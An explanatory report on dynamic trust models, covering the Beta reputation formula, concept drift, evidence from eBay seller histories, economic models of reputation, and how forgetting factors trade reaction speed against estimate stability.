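# How dynamic trust models track changes in an agent's behaviour

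## What is a trust model, and what counts as a change in behaviour?

A trust model is a method for estimating how an agent will behave next from a record of how it has behaved so far. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Someone deciding whether to rely on it usually can't check beforehand, so the record is the best evidence available. According to *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), the source of the field's best-known formula, online auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run reputation schemes. The same mathematics has since spread to file-sharing networks, message routing between mobile devices, multiplayer games and, lately, AI agents that share a memory. Unlike the simplest models, which assume that an agent stays the same, a dynamic trust model allows for the possibility that it has changed.

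Suppose a buyer wants a second-hand camera and finds three sellers offering the same one. The buyer is the trustor, the agent that decides whether to rely on another. Each seller is a trustee, the agent whose behaviour the buyer must estimate. A past sale counts as a success if the camera arrived as described and a failure if it did not. The buyer uses the outcomes it has seen to form a trust estimate, the probability that the seller's next sale will succeed. If the buyer also counts other buyers' reports, the estimate becomes a reputation. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation*, make the same distinction between what the trustor has seen for itself and the opinions of several agents. However, Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, use "trust" and "reputation" interchangeably because their estimates always include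 witnesses' reports.

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) reject reducing trust to a probability. They define trust as a structure of beliefs and goals, and argue that a trustor needs something like a theory of the trustee's mind. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) calls such accounts socio-cognitive and contrasts them with computational models, which work from past behaviour and suit structured or predictable settings. The objection has some merit here, because a buyer who understands why a seller has been honest may foresee when honesty will stop being profitable, while a record of outcomes contains no information about motives. But a buyer can check a probability against what happens next, and without that check it is hard to say which of two models tracks a changing seller better.

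Related research models how a human's trust in a robot rises and falls. For example, *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) does this while holding the robot's reliability constant. Such models describe the trustor, whereas this report is about the trustee.

### The Beta model

Let p be the probability that a given seller completes a sale properly. The buyer does not know p, and before seeing any outcomes treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). For a given p, a particular sequence of s successes and f failures has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. The buyer applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the prior by this quantity and rescaling so that the total probability is 1. The result is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, which gives the model its name.

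The chance that the next sale succeeds is the average of p over that distribution:

∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ᶠ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Substituting it above and below gives

[(s + 1)! f! / (s + f + 2)!] ÷ [s! f! / (s + f + 1)!] = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

In effect, the buyer starts every seller with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of a seller with seven good outcomes and one bad, whose estimate is 8/10, or 0.8. A second seller with two sales, both good, gets 3/4, and so ranks lower despite having no bad outcomes. A third seller with no sales gets 1/2.

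The distribution also shows how certain an estimate is. After seven successes and one failure, its standard deviation is about 0.12. After seventy successes and ten failures, the same ratio, the estimate is 0.87 and the standard deviation falls below 0.04. Some systems include this uncertainty in the score. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a scheme that keeps a separate count of correct answers for each AI agent in each subject area, and starts every count at a neutral 0.5. For high-stakes decisions, it replaces the plain fraction of correct answers with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so seven correct answers out of eight give a score of 0.53 instead of 0.875.

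Pooling means adding up the counts. A buyer who has had two good sales with a seller, and hears from others about five good sales and one bad one, has seven good sales and one bad in total and an estimate of 0.8. The sum makes sense only if the reports are honest and nobody counts the same sale twice.

All of this assumes that p never changes. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, call the Beta model static for this reason, and give the example of an agent that switches by itself between an "on-service" mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode. No single p describes such an agent. The formula also ignores the order of events. A seller with ten good sales followed by ten bad ones scores 11/22, or 0.5, and so does a seller whose ten good and ten bad sales alternated, although most buyers would expect the two to behave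 very differently in future. Player and Griffiths similarly object that any single-number score can rate an agent that performs well half the time and badly the other half the same as one that is always mediocre. The formula's score is also slow to fall when a seller gets worse, because the old successes stay in the count.

### How behaviour can change

Machine learning researchers call the same problem concept drift. A program learns to predict something from data, and the data then stop following the pattern it learned. The researchers' catalogue of changes applies quite well to sellers, but it includes only some of the possible patterns, as Žliobaitė (2010) acknowledges in *Learning under Concept Drift*. If each observation can come from either of two sources, a record of length t allows 2ᵗ different patterns, which is more than a million for twenty sales.

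Let p(t) be the probability that sale number t succeeds. In a sudden switch, p(t) might be 0.95 for the first fifty sales and 0.60 after that, perhaps because the seller has found a cheaper supplier. The simulations in *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* (Liu and Datta, 2012) include a version of this switch, in which an artificial seller turns from honest to dishonest halfway through a hundred transactions.

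The term "gradual drift" covers two kinds of change, which Žliobaitė separates. In the first, an old and a new source operate side by side while the new one takes over. For example, a seller might move stock from a careful warehouse (success rate 0.95) to a careless one (0.60). When 40% of orders ship from the careless warehouse, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. In the second, which Žliobaitė calls incremental, the change happens in many tiny steps, as when packing gets slightly sloppier every week. The difference matters to someone who can see which warehouse a parcel came from, but a buyer who records only success or failure cannot detect it, because a random mixture of two success rates is just another success rate.

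In a periodic cycle, old behaviour returns. For example, deliveries may fail more often each December and recover in January. Žliobaitė counts such a cycle as drift only if its timing is uncertain. If the buyer knows when the bad season will begin, they can keep one record for December and another for the rest of the year. One of Liu and Datta's other artificial sellers also follows a cycle, behaving honestly in several transactions and then cheating in the next.

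Much of the random variation from one interaction to the next is not a change in behaviour. A seller with a constant p of 0.9 still fails one time in ten, and Žliobaitė does not count such noise as drift, because the source of the data has stayed the same. Liu and Datta's third artificial seller changes behaviour at random but remains honest with a probability of, say, 70%. If the draws are independent, this is the constant success rate that the Beta model assumes, even though the seller may look erratic to the buyer.

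The rate itself can also vary randomly. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) reports a simulation with seven participants and thirty time slots, in which random noise shifts each participant's chance of a good rating from slot to slot. One participant also steadily improves and another steadily declines. The improver's reputation climbs from 0.45 to about 0.87 and the decliner's falls from 0.90 into the middle band, so both trends are visible despite the noise. But the simulation averages over roughly 1,500 interactions, and a buyer with only eight sales to look at would find it much harder to tell a trend from noise.

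Last, behaviour may depend on the stakes. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly by rating each other favourably and partly through honest sales. Liu and Datta describe the general pattern, in which a seller builds a reputation by being honest over cheap items and then cheats on an expensive one. It is debatable whether such a seller changes, because he may have followed the rule "be honest when little money is involved" from the start.

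### What concept drift adds

The formal definition of concept drift helps with that puzzle. Let X be the features known before a transaction, such as the price, the type of goods and the seller's time on the site, and let y be the outcome. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) define drift as any change over time in the joint distribution of X and y. They distinguish real drift, a change in the probability of y given X, from virtual drift, a change in how often values of X occur. In *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues use the term mainly for changes in the relation between input and outcome.

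Suppose a seller properly completes 98% of sales under $100 and 40% of more expensive sales, and these rates never change. When one sale in twenty is expensive, the overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.95. When half the sales are expensive, it drops to 0.69. A buyer who ignores prices sees a sharp decline, while one who records them can see that only the mix of sales has changed, which is virtual drift. If the seller also started to fail on cheap orders, the relation between price and outcome would change, which is real drift.

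So whether a trustee has "changed" depends partly on what the trustor records. Cerqueira and colleagues note that virtual drift can be detected without any record of outcomes, whereas detecting real drift typically requires one. On an auction site, a buyer can notice a seller's listings moving towards expensive goods before any sale has gone wrong. But buyers can't learn that the seller has become careless with every kind of order until somebody receives a bad parcel.

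### Telling a change from bad luck

Suppose a seller has long succeeded in 90% of sales, and two of the latest five fail. If nothing has changed, the probability of two or more failures in five is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08.

A group of five sales this bad can easily occur by chance in a long record. Over a hundred sales, split into twenty successive groups of five, a perfectly steady seller has an 82% chance of producing at least one. A buyer who raises the alarm every time this happens will mostly accuse honest sellers.

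A better calculation compares two explanations. Say the alternative is that the seller's success rate has dropped to 0.6, and that before these five sales the buyer put the chance of such a drop at 5%. Each failure is four times as likely under the lower rate (0.4 against 0.1), and each success two-thirds as likely (0.6 against 0.9). Two failures and three successes therefore multiply the odds of a change by 4² × (2/3)³, about 4.7. The odds go from 1 to 19 to roughly 1 to 4, and the probability of a change from 5% to 20%. Bad luck is still the better bet. If failures keep arriving at the same rate, the picture turns:

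| Latest sales | Failures among them | Probability that the seller has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 54% |
| 20 | 8 | 96% |

Smaller changes take far longer to establish. If the success rate has slipped only to 0.8, and failures arrive at exactly the expected rate, the buyer needs about 130 sales to become 95% sure of the change, compared with about 19 for the drop to 0.6. Real buyers would need more because, unlike the buyer in this example, they don't know the two possible rates or when the change would have happened. Gradual drift is even harder to detect because, as Žliobaitė observes, the first few results from a new source are easy to mistake for noise.

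This creates an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and speed. Cerqueira and colleagues describe it for change detectors, which are statistical tests that signal when recent data no longer fit earlier data. A detector that gathers more observations should be more accurate, but it will have a longer detection delay, the time between a real change and the signal. A detector set to react sooner will raise more false alarms, which are signals of a change that never happened. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Someone buying a phone case can wait longer for evidence than someone buying a painting, who has more to lose if the signal comes late.

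Waiting helps only if the new behaviour lasts. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, state that drift can be told from noise only if the new pattern remains stable for some time. A fraud planned for one large sale never meets this condition, because it produces only one bad outcome. A buyer who hopes to avoid that outcome has to look at the price or at what the seller stands to gain.

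## Do agents change after they have earned trust, and why?

Some of the best evidence comes from online marketplaces, which keep a dated record of how buyers rated each seller. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) used eBay feedback histories to follow the same sellers over time. They found that a seller's sales grew by 5% per week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% per week after it. At those rates, a seller with 20 sales a week would have about 33 a week after ten weeks of growth, or about 9 after ten weeks of decline.

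The fall in sales reflects a change in buyers' behaviour. The evidence about sellers is that further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, although they had much less impact. In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain the faster arrival with a model in which the first negative rating makes a seller's reputation less valuable, so the seller has less to protect and puts in less effort.

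That explanation may not be right, because a snapshot of many sellers could show the same pattern even if no seller had changed. Suppose half of all sellers fail in 1% of sales and half in 10%. On first sales, the failure rate is 5.5%. Of the sellers whose first sale fails, ten in eleven are from the group that fails 10% of the time, so 9.2% of their second sales fail. Panel data help because they let researchers compare each seller with its own past.

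Buyers might also become harsher towards a seller who already has a negative comment. Cabral and Hortacsu had a student compare first and second negative comments in random order, and the student found the second one nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. This is decent evidence against a change in tone, but it covers only the buyers who chose to complain. If an existing negative comment encourages mildly annoyed buyers to post one too, complaints will become more frequent even though the parcels are as good as before. Or the seller may have got worse before the first negative comment, perhaps because of a bad supplier, and that one fault caused all the complaints. These possibilities can't be distinguished from ratings alone. Delivery dates and refund records would help, because they depend less on who decides to complain.

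The study also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave the site, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. A seller who has decided to quit has little reason to keep providing good service. But an honest seller whose supplier goes bankrupt would also get many complaints in a short time and then close. In both cases, the lifetime average overstates how well the seller's last few sales will go.

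Some records are misleading from the start. The 2004 version reports evidence that sellers built up favourable feedback by buying things before they began to sell. Such a seller may start with a perfect score that shows only that they paid for their purchases.

### Causes with and without intent

Much of the change a trustor sees happens without the agent deciding to behave differently. Player and Griffiths mention seasonal swings, faulty devices, supply chain problems and network traffic as causes. They also note that an agent may delegate parts of a job to others in a group, so its record partly reflects their work. The group's members and their motives can change over time.

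Success can itself make an agent less reliable by bringing in more work than it can handle. If a seller can pack fifty orders a week properly and a good reputation brings in eighty, thirty will go out late or badly packed. The success rate drops to 62.5%, even though the seller is as conscientious as ever.

Software agents can also change for reasons that don't apply to people. In *The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, a thesis on cooperation between agents that may turn on each other, Seymour (2009) gives the examples of a hacker who alters an agent's programming and a random bit flip that makes it behave erratically. Seymour also mentions deliberate fraud like the fake eBay painting, in which a seller exploits a good rating to cheat buyers of expensive items.

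A seller's temptation to cheat depends on the price of the item and on how long the seller plans to stay, and buyers can usually see only the price. Suppose a seller makes 10% profit on each honest sale, the usual item costs $50, and the seller expects to make 200 more sales. The future profit at stake is 200 × $5 = $1,000. Taking the money for an item of price P without sending it saves the cost of the goods, 0.9P. If cheating once ends all future sales and brings no other punishment, it pays only when P is above about $1,111. If the same seller plans to retire after ten more sales, only $50 is at stake, and cheating pays on any item priced above about $56.

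If a seller can sell the business name on retiring, the name's reputation stays valuable to the seller until the end. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, finds that old and young agents have equally strong incentives when names can be traded. But a sold name still carries the record of its previous owner, although someone else now fills the orders. In Tadelis's model, more able agents cannot outbid less able ones for a good name, so customers can't infer much about the new owner from the purchase.

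An honest agent may also start doing the wrong thing to protect its reputation, even though its motives haven't changed. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT lecture slide deck, presents Ely and Välimäki's example of a car mechanic. Customers can see whether the mechanic replaced an engine or did a tune-up, but not which the car needed. Since bad mechanics always replace the engine, a good one who happens to have seen many ruined engines starts to look bad. At some point he will do a tune-up on a car that needs an engine, to prove that he is honest. Customers foresee this and stop hiring him.

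### Why a false reputation fades

Economists have a more general argument about how long an agent will keep up good behaviour. Mailath and Samuelson's (2013) survey, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, starts from the following game. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer orders a customised product | Buyer orders a standard product |
|---|---|---|
| Seller takes care | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
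| Seller cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller earns 1 more by cutting corners than by taking care, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer wants the customised product only if the chance that the seller will take care is at least one half. In a single sale, the seller therefore cuts corners, the buyer doesn't order the customised product, and each ends up with 1. Both would do better if the seller could credibly promise to take care.

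Now suppose a few sellers are honest by nature and always take care, while the rest are opportunists who take care only when it pays. Buyers can't tell them apart at first, so a patient opportunist can earn an average of nearly 2 per sale by imitating an honest seller. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that such a reputation cannot last forever, because in every equilibrium of their model, buyers who face an opportunist eventually become almost certain that it is one.

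The proof works by contradiction. If buyers stayed unsure forever, the opportunist's results would have to look just like an honest seller's, so the opportunist would have to take care nearly all the time. Buyers would then treat it as honest, and a single extra bad outcome would hardly affect their opinion. The opportunist could therefore take less care with little harm to its reputation, and would do so. Together, these lapses would reveal to buyers that the seller is an opportunist, which contradicts the assumption that they stay unsure.

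Buyers can take a long time to tell an opportunistic seller from an honest one. Suppose careful packing succeeds 95% of the time and careless packing 60%. An opportunist who is careless with one order in ten then succeeds 91.5% of the time, compared with 95% for an honest seller who always packs carefully. A buyer who starts out thinking both kinds equally likely would typically need about 270 sales to become 95% sure which kind a seller is, and many sellers will have left the market by then.

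The theorem also assumes that a seller's type never changes, and that each buyer trades once but can see the public record. Outcomes must be noisy enough that any outcome can follow from any action, but a long enough record must still reveal any fixed way of behaving. Buyers must have a single best response to the honest type, and the honest type's behaviour must not be worthwhile for an opportunist in a one-off sale. The noise matters a lot because, if buyers could observe care directly, one lapse would expose the opportunist, and the fear of that could keep it careful indefinitely.

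### Why the possibility of replacement can keep a seller careful

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of long-run reputation needs a way to keep renewing buyers' uncertainty. Mailath and Samuelson (2001) had already built such a model in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*. In their model, an inept firm can only make low effort, while a competent firm can choose its level of effort. Firms occasionally leave, and a newcomer takes over the old name and its reputation. In the version in their later survey, buyers can't see when this happens. Losing a key employee or an essential supplier would have the same effect as a takeover.

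Suppose an item is worth $100 if the sale goes well and nothing otherwise. A competent seller who takes care succeeds 90% of the time and an inept one 60%, and buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth. The table shows how much the outcome of one sale affects the price of the next.

| Chance of a takeover after each sale | Buyers' belief that the seller is competent | Next price after a good sale | Next price after a bad sale |
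|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $78.00 | $66.00 |
| None | 99.9% | $89.98 | $89.88 |
| 2%, half of newcomers competent | 97.1% | $89.12 | $86.52 |

Without takeovers, a seller with an excellent reputation loses ten cents from a bad sale, so it has little reason to take care. With takeovers, buyers' confidence can never rise above about 97.1%, however many good sales they see. A bad sale then costs the seller $2.60 on the next item alone, because it might mean that somebody inept has taken over. A competent seller may therefore benefit from its customers' constant worry that this has happened.

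The theorem guarantees an equilibrium with lasting care only if care is cheap enough. Let c be the cost of care, δ the value of a dollar at the next sale relative to one now, and λ the chance that no takeover occurs. In this example, a sufficient condition is that the next price is higher after a good sale than after a bad one by at least c ÷ (0.3 × δλ), where 0.3 is the difference in success rates. With δ = 0.99, this holds at every belief buyers can reach if care costs no more than about 14 cents per item, which would pay for little packaging. The condition is hardest to meet for a seller with a terrible reputation, because buyers attribute a good sale to luck. The true limit on cost is higher, since the condition includes only the effect on the next price.

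To sustain effort, takeovers also have to happen, but not too often. Wolitzky points out that if a new type arrives after every sale, the record contains no information about the current seller, and no seller makes an effort. If types never change, effort disappears from every equilibrium in which the seller doesn't randomise. Even at rates between these extremes, there is always a second equilibrium in which buyers expect no effort and sellers make none. Gradual change can also sustain effort. In a related model by Holmström, nobody knows a worker's ability at first. If ability is fixed, effort fades as employers learn it, but if ability drifts by small random steps, effort settles at a positive level.

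Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, study what a seller can earn after any history, however bad. They too assume that sellers are replaced at random without buyers observing it, and that some possible types of seller are committed to good behaviour. If 1% of sellers change hands after each sale and 10% of newcomers are honest by nature, buyers always see at least a 0.1% chance that the current seller is honest. This is enough to make rebuilding a reputation worthwhile for a sufficiently patient seller. As sellers become more patient and replacement becomes rarer, the guaranteed payoff approaches what the seller could get by committing to good behaviour, provided that replacement doesn't become rare too quickly. This result about payoffs does not imply that the seller behaves well in every sale.

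Replacing sellers can also lead to repeated cheating. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Phelan in which buyers see the seller's effort perfectly and an opportunist builds a reputation, exploits it by cheating, and then rebuilds it. Suppose sellers are replaced 5% of the time and half of the newcomers are honest by nature. As long as buyers think the seller is probably an opportunist, an opportunist sometimes takes care and sometimes cheats, so that the overall chance of a good sale is exactly one half.

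| Good sales since the last bad one | Belief that the seller is honest by nature | Chance that the next sale is good | Beta model started at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 7% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 66% | 66% | 83% |

An opportunist is certain to cheat after four good sales. The Beta model is too optimistic throughout those sales because it treats each one as evidence of a fixed success rate, when the seller is partly building trust in order to cheat later. Defences against sellers who alternate between honest sales and cheating depend on how the trustor weights their past behaviour.

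### What a buyer should do with old evidence

In these models a new owner's type is independent of the previous owner's, so a buyer can learn nothing about the current seller from outcomes before a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 2% per sale, the chance that the current seller was already in charge k sales ago is 0.98ᵏ, which is about one half for k = 34 and 13% for k = 100. A buyer who allows for replacement should therefore give older outcomes less weight.

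How much the possibility of a change matters depends on what has happened recently. In the example of the 90% and 60% sellers, suppose a buyer starts with even odds and sees twenty good sales followed by three bad ones. If types are fixed, the buyer should still be 98% sure that the seller is competent, and should expect the next sale to succeed with probability 0.89. With the same sales but a 2% chance of a takeover after each one, the buyer should be only 32% sure that the seller is competent, and should expect the next sale to succeed with probability of about 0.70.

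But takeovers in these models happen at random, as likely before a cheap sale as before an expensive one, whereas real sellers can choose when to start cheating. A buyer who assumes a 2% chance of change on every sale will be too suspicious of a seller with years of business ahead and far too trusting of one who is about to retire and has just listed a $2,000 camera. No constant rate of discounting old evidence fixes this, because that evidence may all be accurate and the seller may still cheat on the next sale.

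The equilibrium in which competent sellers always take care also fits the eBay evidence poorly. If sellers try less hard after a first negative rating, reputation is not keeping them careful when they most need to recover. A model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, which Wolitzky also presents, fits better. In this model, quality depends on past investment, and buyers may learn about it through occasional breakdowns that only a low-quality seller can have. A seller with a good reputation works to protect it, but stops trying after a breakdown because buyers no longer expect any improvement. Negative ratings on eBay are less conclusive than breakdowns because good sellers get them too, so one would expect a smaller loss of effort.

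Replacement could keep a seller honest, but so could an agreement among buyers to pay a low price for some time after every bad sale. Such an agreement can keep the seller careful even when everyone knows that the seller is competent. Mailath and Samuelson exclude these agreements because they have in mind customers who see only their own results and can't coordinate. That assumption is reasonable for a restaurant, but less so for a site that publishes every seller's ratings.

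Finally, sellers can abandon a bad record. In *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, Vial and Zurita (2013) model a competitive market and find that firms that have done poorly leave and that some return under a new name. In the steady state, newcomers have the lowest reputation of any active firms, because a firm with a worse one would do better to start again. The Beta model gives a newcomer 0.5 and a seller with three good sales and five bad ones 0.4. If a new name costs nothing, that seller would gain by starting again, and a buyer who trusts every newcomer at 0.5 trusts some of them too much.

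## Why does an average of past outcomes react late, and how much does forgetting help?

The Beta model reacts late because it counts a seller's first sale as much as the latest one. After 100 successes in a row, the estimate is 101/102, or 0.99. If every later sale fails, the estimate after f failures is 101/(102 + f), so it takes 100 failures to bring it down to 0.5. After 1,000 successes, it would take 1,000 failures. The delay therefore grows with the number of past successes, and the model is slowest to react to the sellers that buyers trust most.

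Smaller changes take just as long. If a seller's success rate drops from 0.95 to 0.60 after 100 sales, the estimate takes about 100 more sales to get halfway to the new rate.

Because the average ignores the order of outcomes, it also settles near 0.5 for a seller who alternates between ten good sales and ten bad ones, so its estimate is wrong before every sale.

### Windows and forgetting factors

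The simplest remedy is a sliding window, in which the buyer applies the Beta formula to only the last m outcomes. With m = 10, a seller on a long run of successes has an estimate of 11/12, or about 0.92. Five failures bring it down to 0.5, and after ten the good run no longer affects the estimate. But each outcome keeps its full weight until it drops out of the window, and the buyer has to store all ten in order.

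With a forgetting factor r, old outcomes fade gradually and the buyer stores only two numbers, the weighted successes S and the weighted failures F. At each new outcome, the buyer multiplies both by r and adds 1 to the one that applies:

After a success: S becomes rS + 1, and F becomes rF.

After a failure: S becomes rS, and F becomes rF + 1.

The estimate is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), as in the Beta model. ElSalamouny and colleagues give an example with r = 0.5 and five successes in a row. S rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and about 1.94, which gives an estimate of 0.75, compared with 0.86 in the ordinary Beta model. When the next sale fails, S halves to 0.97, F becomes 1, and the estimate drops just below 0.5, while the ordinary model still gives 0.75. Most buyers would probably find r = 0.5 too sensitive, since a single failure outweighs all five successes.

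An outcome n sales ago has weight rⁿ, so the total weight of a long record is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

This number is the effective memory, which is 10 sales at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule by Buchegger and Le Boudec that inverts the formula to get r = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour should stay the same. The rule includes no method for estimating m, and a buyer who knew m would already know most of what the model is meant to estimate.

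Giving recent outcomes more weight does not always stop the delay from growing with the length of the record. Salehi-Abari and White describe the formulas of two well-known models for trading agents, Regret and FIRE, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. Regret weights a rating in proportion to the time when the trustor recorded it, so the hundredth rating counts twice as much as the fiftieth. After 100 good ratings, 42 bad ones are enough to outweigh them, but after 1,000 good ratings it takes 415. FIRE uses the weight e^(−age/λ), which is a forgetting factor applied to time. With λ = 9.5 days, for instance, ratings lose about 10% of their weight every day.

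Forgetting by time also changes an estimate when there are no new interactions. If a buyer forgets only as interactions accumulate, their estimate of a seller they last used three years ago stays the same. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths, in *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation*, move trust gradually back towards its initial value when there has been no recent contact. In the Beta model, a seller with S = 10 and F = 0 has an estimate of 0.92. If time alone reduces S to 1, the estimate falls to 0.67, although the seller has done nothing wrong.

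### Speed against steadiness

Let M be the effective memory, 1/(1 − r). After a long good run, S is M and F is nearly zero. After k straight failures, S is Mrᵏ and the estimate is (Mrᵏ + 1)/(M + 2). The estimate falls below 0.5 once rᵏ is below 0.5, which takes 7 failures at r = 0.9 and 69 at r = 0.99.

The price of a fast reaction is that the estimate also moves when nothing has changed. For a steady seller with success rate p, its standard deviation is

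√[p(1 − p)/(1 − r²)] ÷ (M + 2).

The table gives the result for a seller whose success rate is always 0.8.

| Forgetting factor r | Effective memory | Straight failures to fall below 0.5 after a long good run | Average estimate for the steady seller | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

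The average estimate is too low because the Beta model's two imaginary outcomes keep their full weight while the real outcomes fade. With a short memory, the imaginary outcomes pull every seller's estimate noticeably towards 0.5.

These fluctuations can lead a buyer to choose the wrong seller. Suppose the buyer compares this seller with another whose success rate is always 0.7. The worse seller has the higher estimate about a quarter of the time at r = 0.9 and about 1% of the time at r = 0.99.

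A forgetting factor has some advantage over a window because it reacts faster at first. With r = 0.9, the weighted average of a steady seller's outcomes varies as much as an ordinary average of the last 19. If the seller's success rate suddenly changes, the weighted average gets halfway to the new rate after 7 sales, while the 19-sale window takes 10. But after 19 sales the window contains nothing from before the change, while the old outcomes still make up 14% of the weighted average.

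### A ceiling on confidence

Forgetting also limits how sure a buyer can be. The two parameters of the Beta distribution are S + 1 and F + 1, so their sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − r) + 2. At r = 0.9 the limit is 12, of which 10 comes from real outcomes and 2 from imaginary ones. (The text of ElSalamouny and colleagues' paper gives a limit of 10, comparable to eight observations, but its equations give 12.) However long the record is, the buyer is no more certain than after ten sales under the ordinary Beta model.

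For a seller who has never failed, the distribution at this limit has parameters 11 and 1. The probability that the success rate is below x is x¹¹, which equals 5% at x = 0.76. So even after a million successful sales, the buyer can be 95% sure only that the success rate is above 0.76. To be equally sure that it is above 0.95, the buyer would need an r of about 0.983, but the estimate would then take 40 straight failures to fall below 0.5.

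This ceiling is reasonable if sellers change every ten or twenty sales, because older outcomes then have little bearing on the next one. It is a serious problem if most sellers behave consistently and the buyer wants strong evidence before buying something expensive.

### When forgetting reduces the error

ElSalamouny and colleagues derived a formula for the error to find out which of these situations favours forgetting. The error is the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities that the next interaction will succeed, after a very long record. They represented the trustee as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and sets the chance of success.

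The test system has four states, in which the trustee succeeds with probability 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. From one interaction to the next, the trustee stays in its state with a probability called the stability. Otherwise it moves to one of the other three states, each equally likely. Over time it spends a quarter of its interactions in each state, so its long-run success rate is 0.5.

The general formula uses matrices, but for this system it becomes fairly short. Let q be the stability and c = (4q − 1)/3, which measures how strongly the next success rate depends on the current one. Then

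Error = [0.25 + 0.29rc/(1 − rc)] ÷ [(1 − r²)(M + 2)²] − 0.29c ÷ [(M + 2)(1 − rc)] + 0.145c².

The first term is how much the estimate fluctuates. The 0.25 in it comes from luck in single outcomes, and the rest comes from the trustee moving between states. The second term lowers the error to the extent that the estimate rises and falls with the true probability. The last term is how much the true probability varies, which is the whole error for a buyer who always guesses 0.5. The pull of the imaginary outcomes on the estimate cancels out here, but the general formula includes it for systems with a different average success rate.

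Putting numbers into the formula gives this table:

| Stability | Average number of interactions in a state | Best r | Error at the best r | Error at r = 0.9 | Error without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1 (no forgetting) | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.141 |
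| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.145 |

When the trustee changes state more often than not, recent outcomes predict the next one poorly, and the long-run average does better. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting is sensible only if changes are fairly infrequent. In *Exponential Decay in Probabilistic Trust Models*, a set of slides on the same work, Sassone is more restrictive and recommends forgetting for very stable systems.

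Changes in behaviour don't have to be very infrequent for forgetting to help. In the four-state system, it starts to help at a stability of about 0.46, though the benefit is small near that point. At a stability of 0.5, the best forgetting factor reduces the error only from 0.016 to 0.011, whereas at 0.999 it removes about 95% of the error.

Even the best forgetting factor leaves a large error when states last about ten interactions. The squared error is 0.036, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.19. Each state lasts long enough to matter to the buyer but ends before the buyer can learn it.

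ElSalamouny and colleagues also warn that the choice of r is critical in very stable systems. At a stability of 0.99, raising r from 0.87 to 0.99 nearly quadruples the error, to 0.080. The error depends on the length of the memory relative to the time between changes. As both grow without limit, the error approaches 0.036 if the memory is always a quarter of the average time in a state, and 0.073 if it is always three quarters. Their formula therefore has no single limit when r and the stability both approach 1. If the trustee never changes at all, the ordinary Beta model is best, and its error shrinks to zero.

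The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary model because it assumes an endless record. A buyer with only twenty outcomes from a trustee that changes every thousand has little outdated evidence to forget. The analysis also assumes that changes are random, so it doesn't show how well forgetting works against a trustee that chooses when to change.

### Letting the record set the rate

Since nobody knows the right r in advance, Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, calculate it from how well the seller's past behaviour has predicted its present behaviour. They treat the buyer's own records like a witness's report on the seller. The buyer gives old records more weight when that report proves accurate and less weight when it proves wrong.

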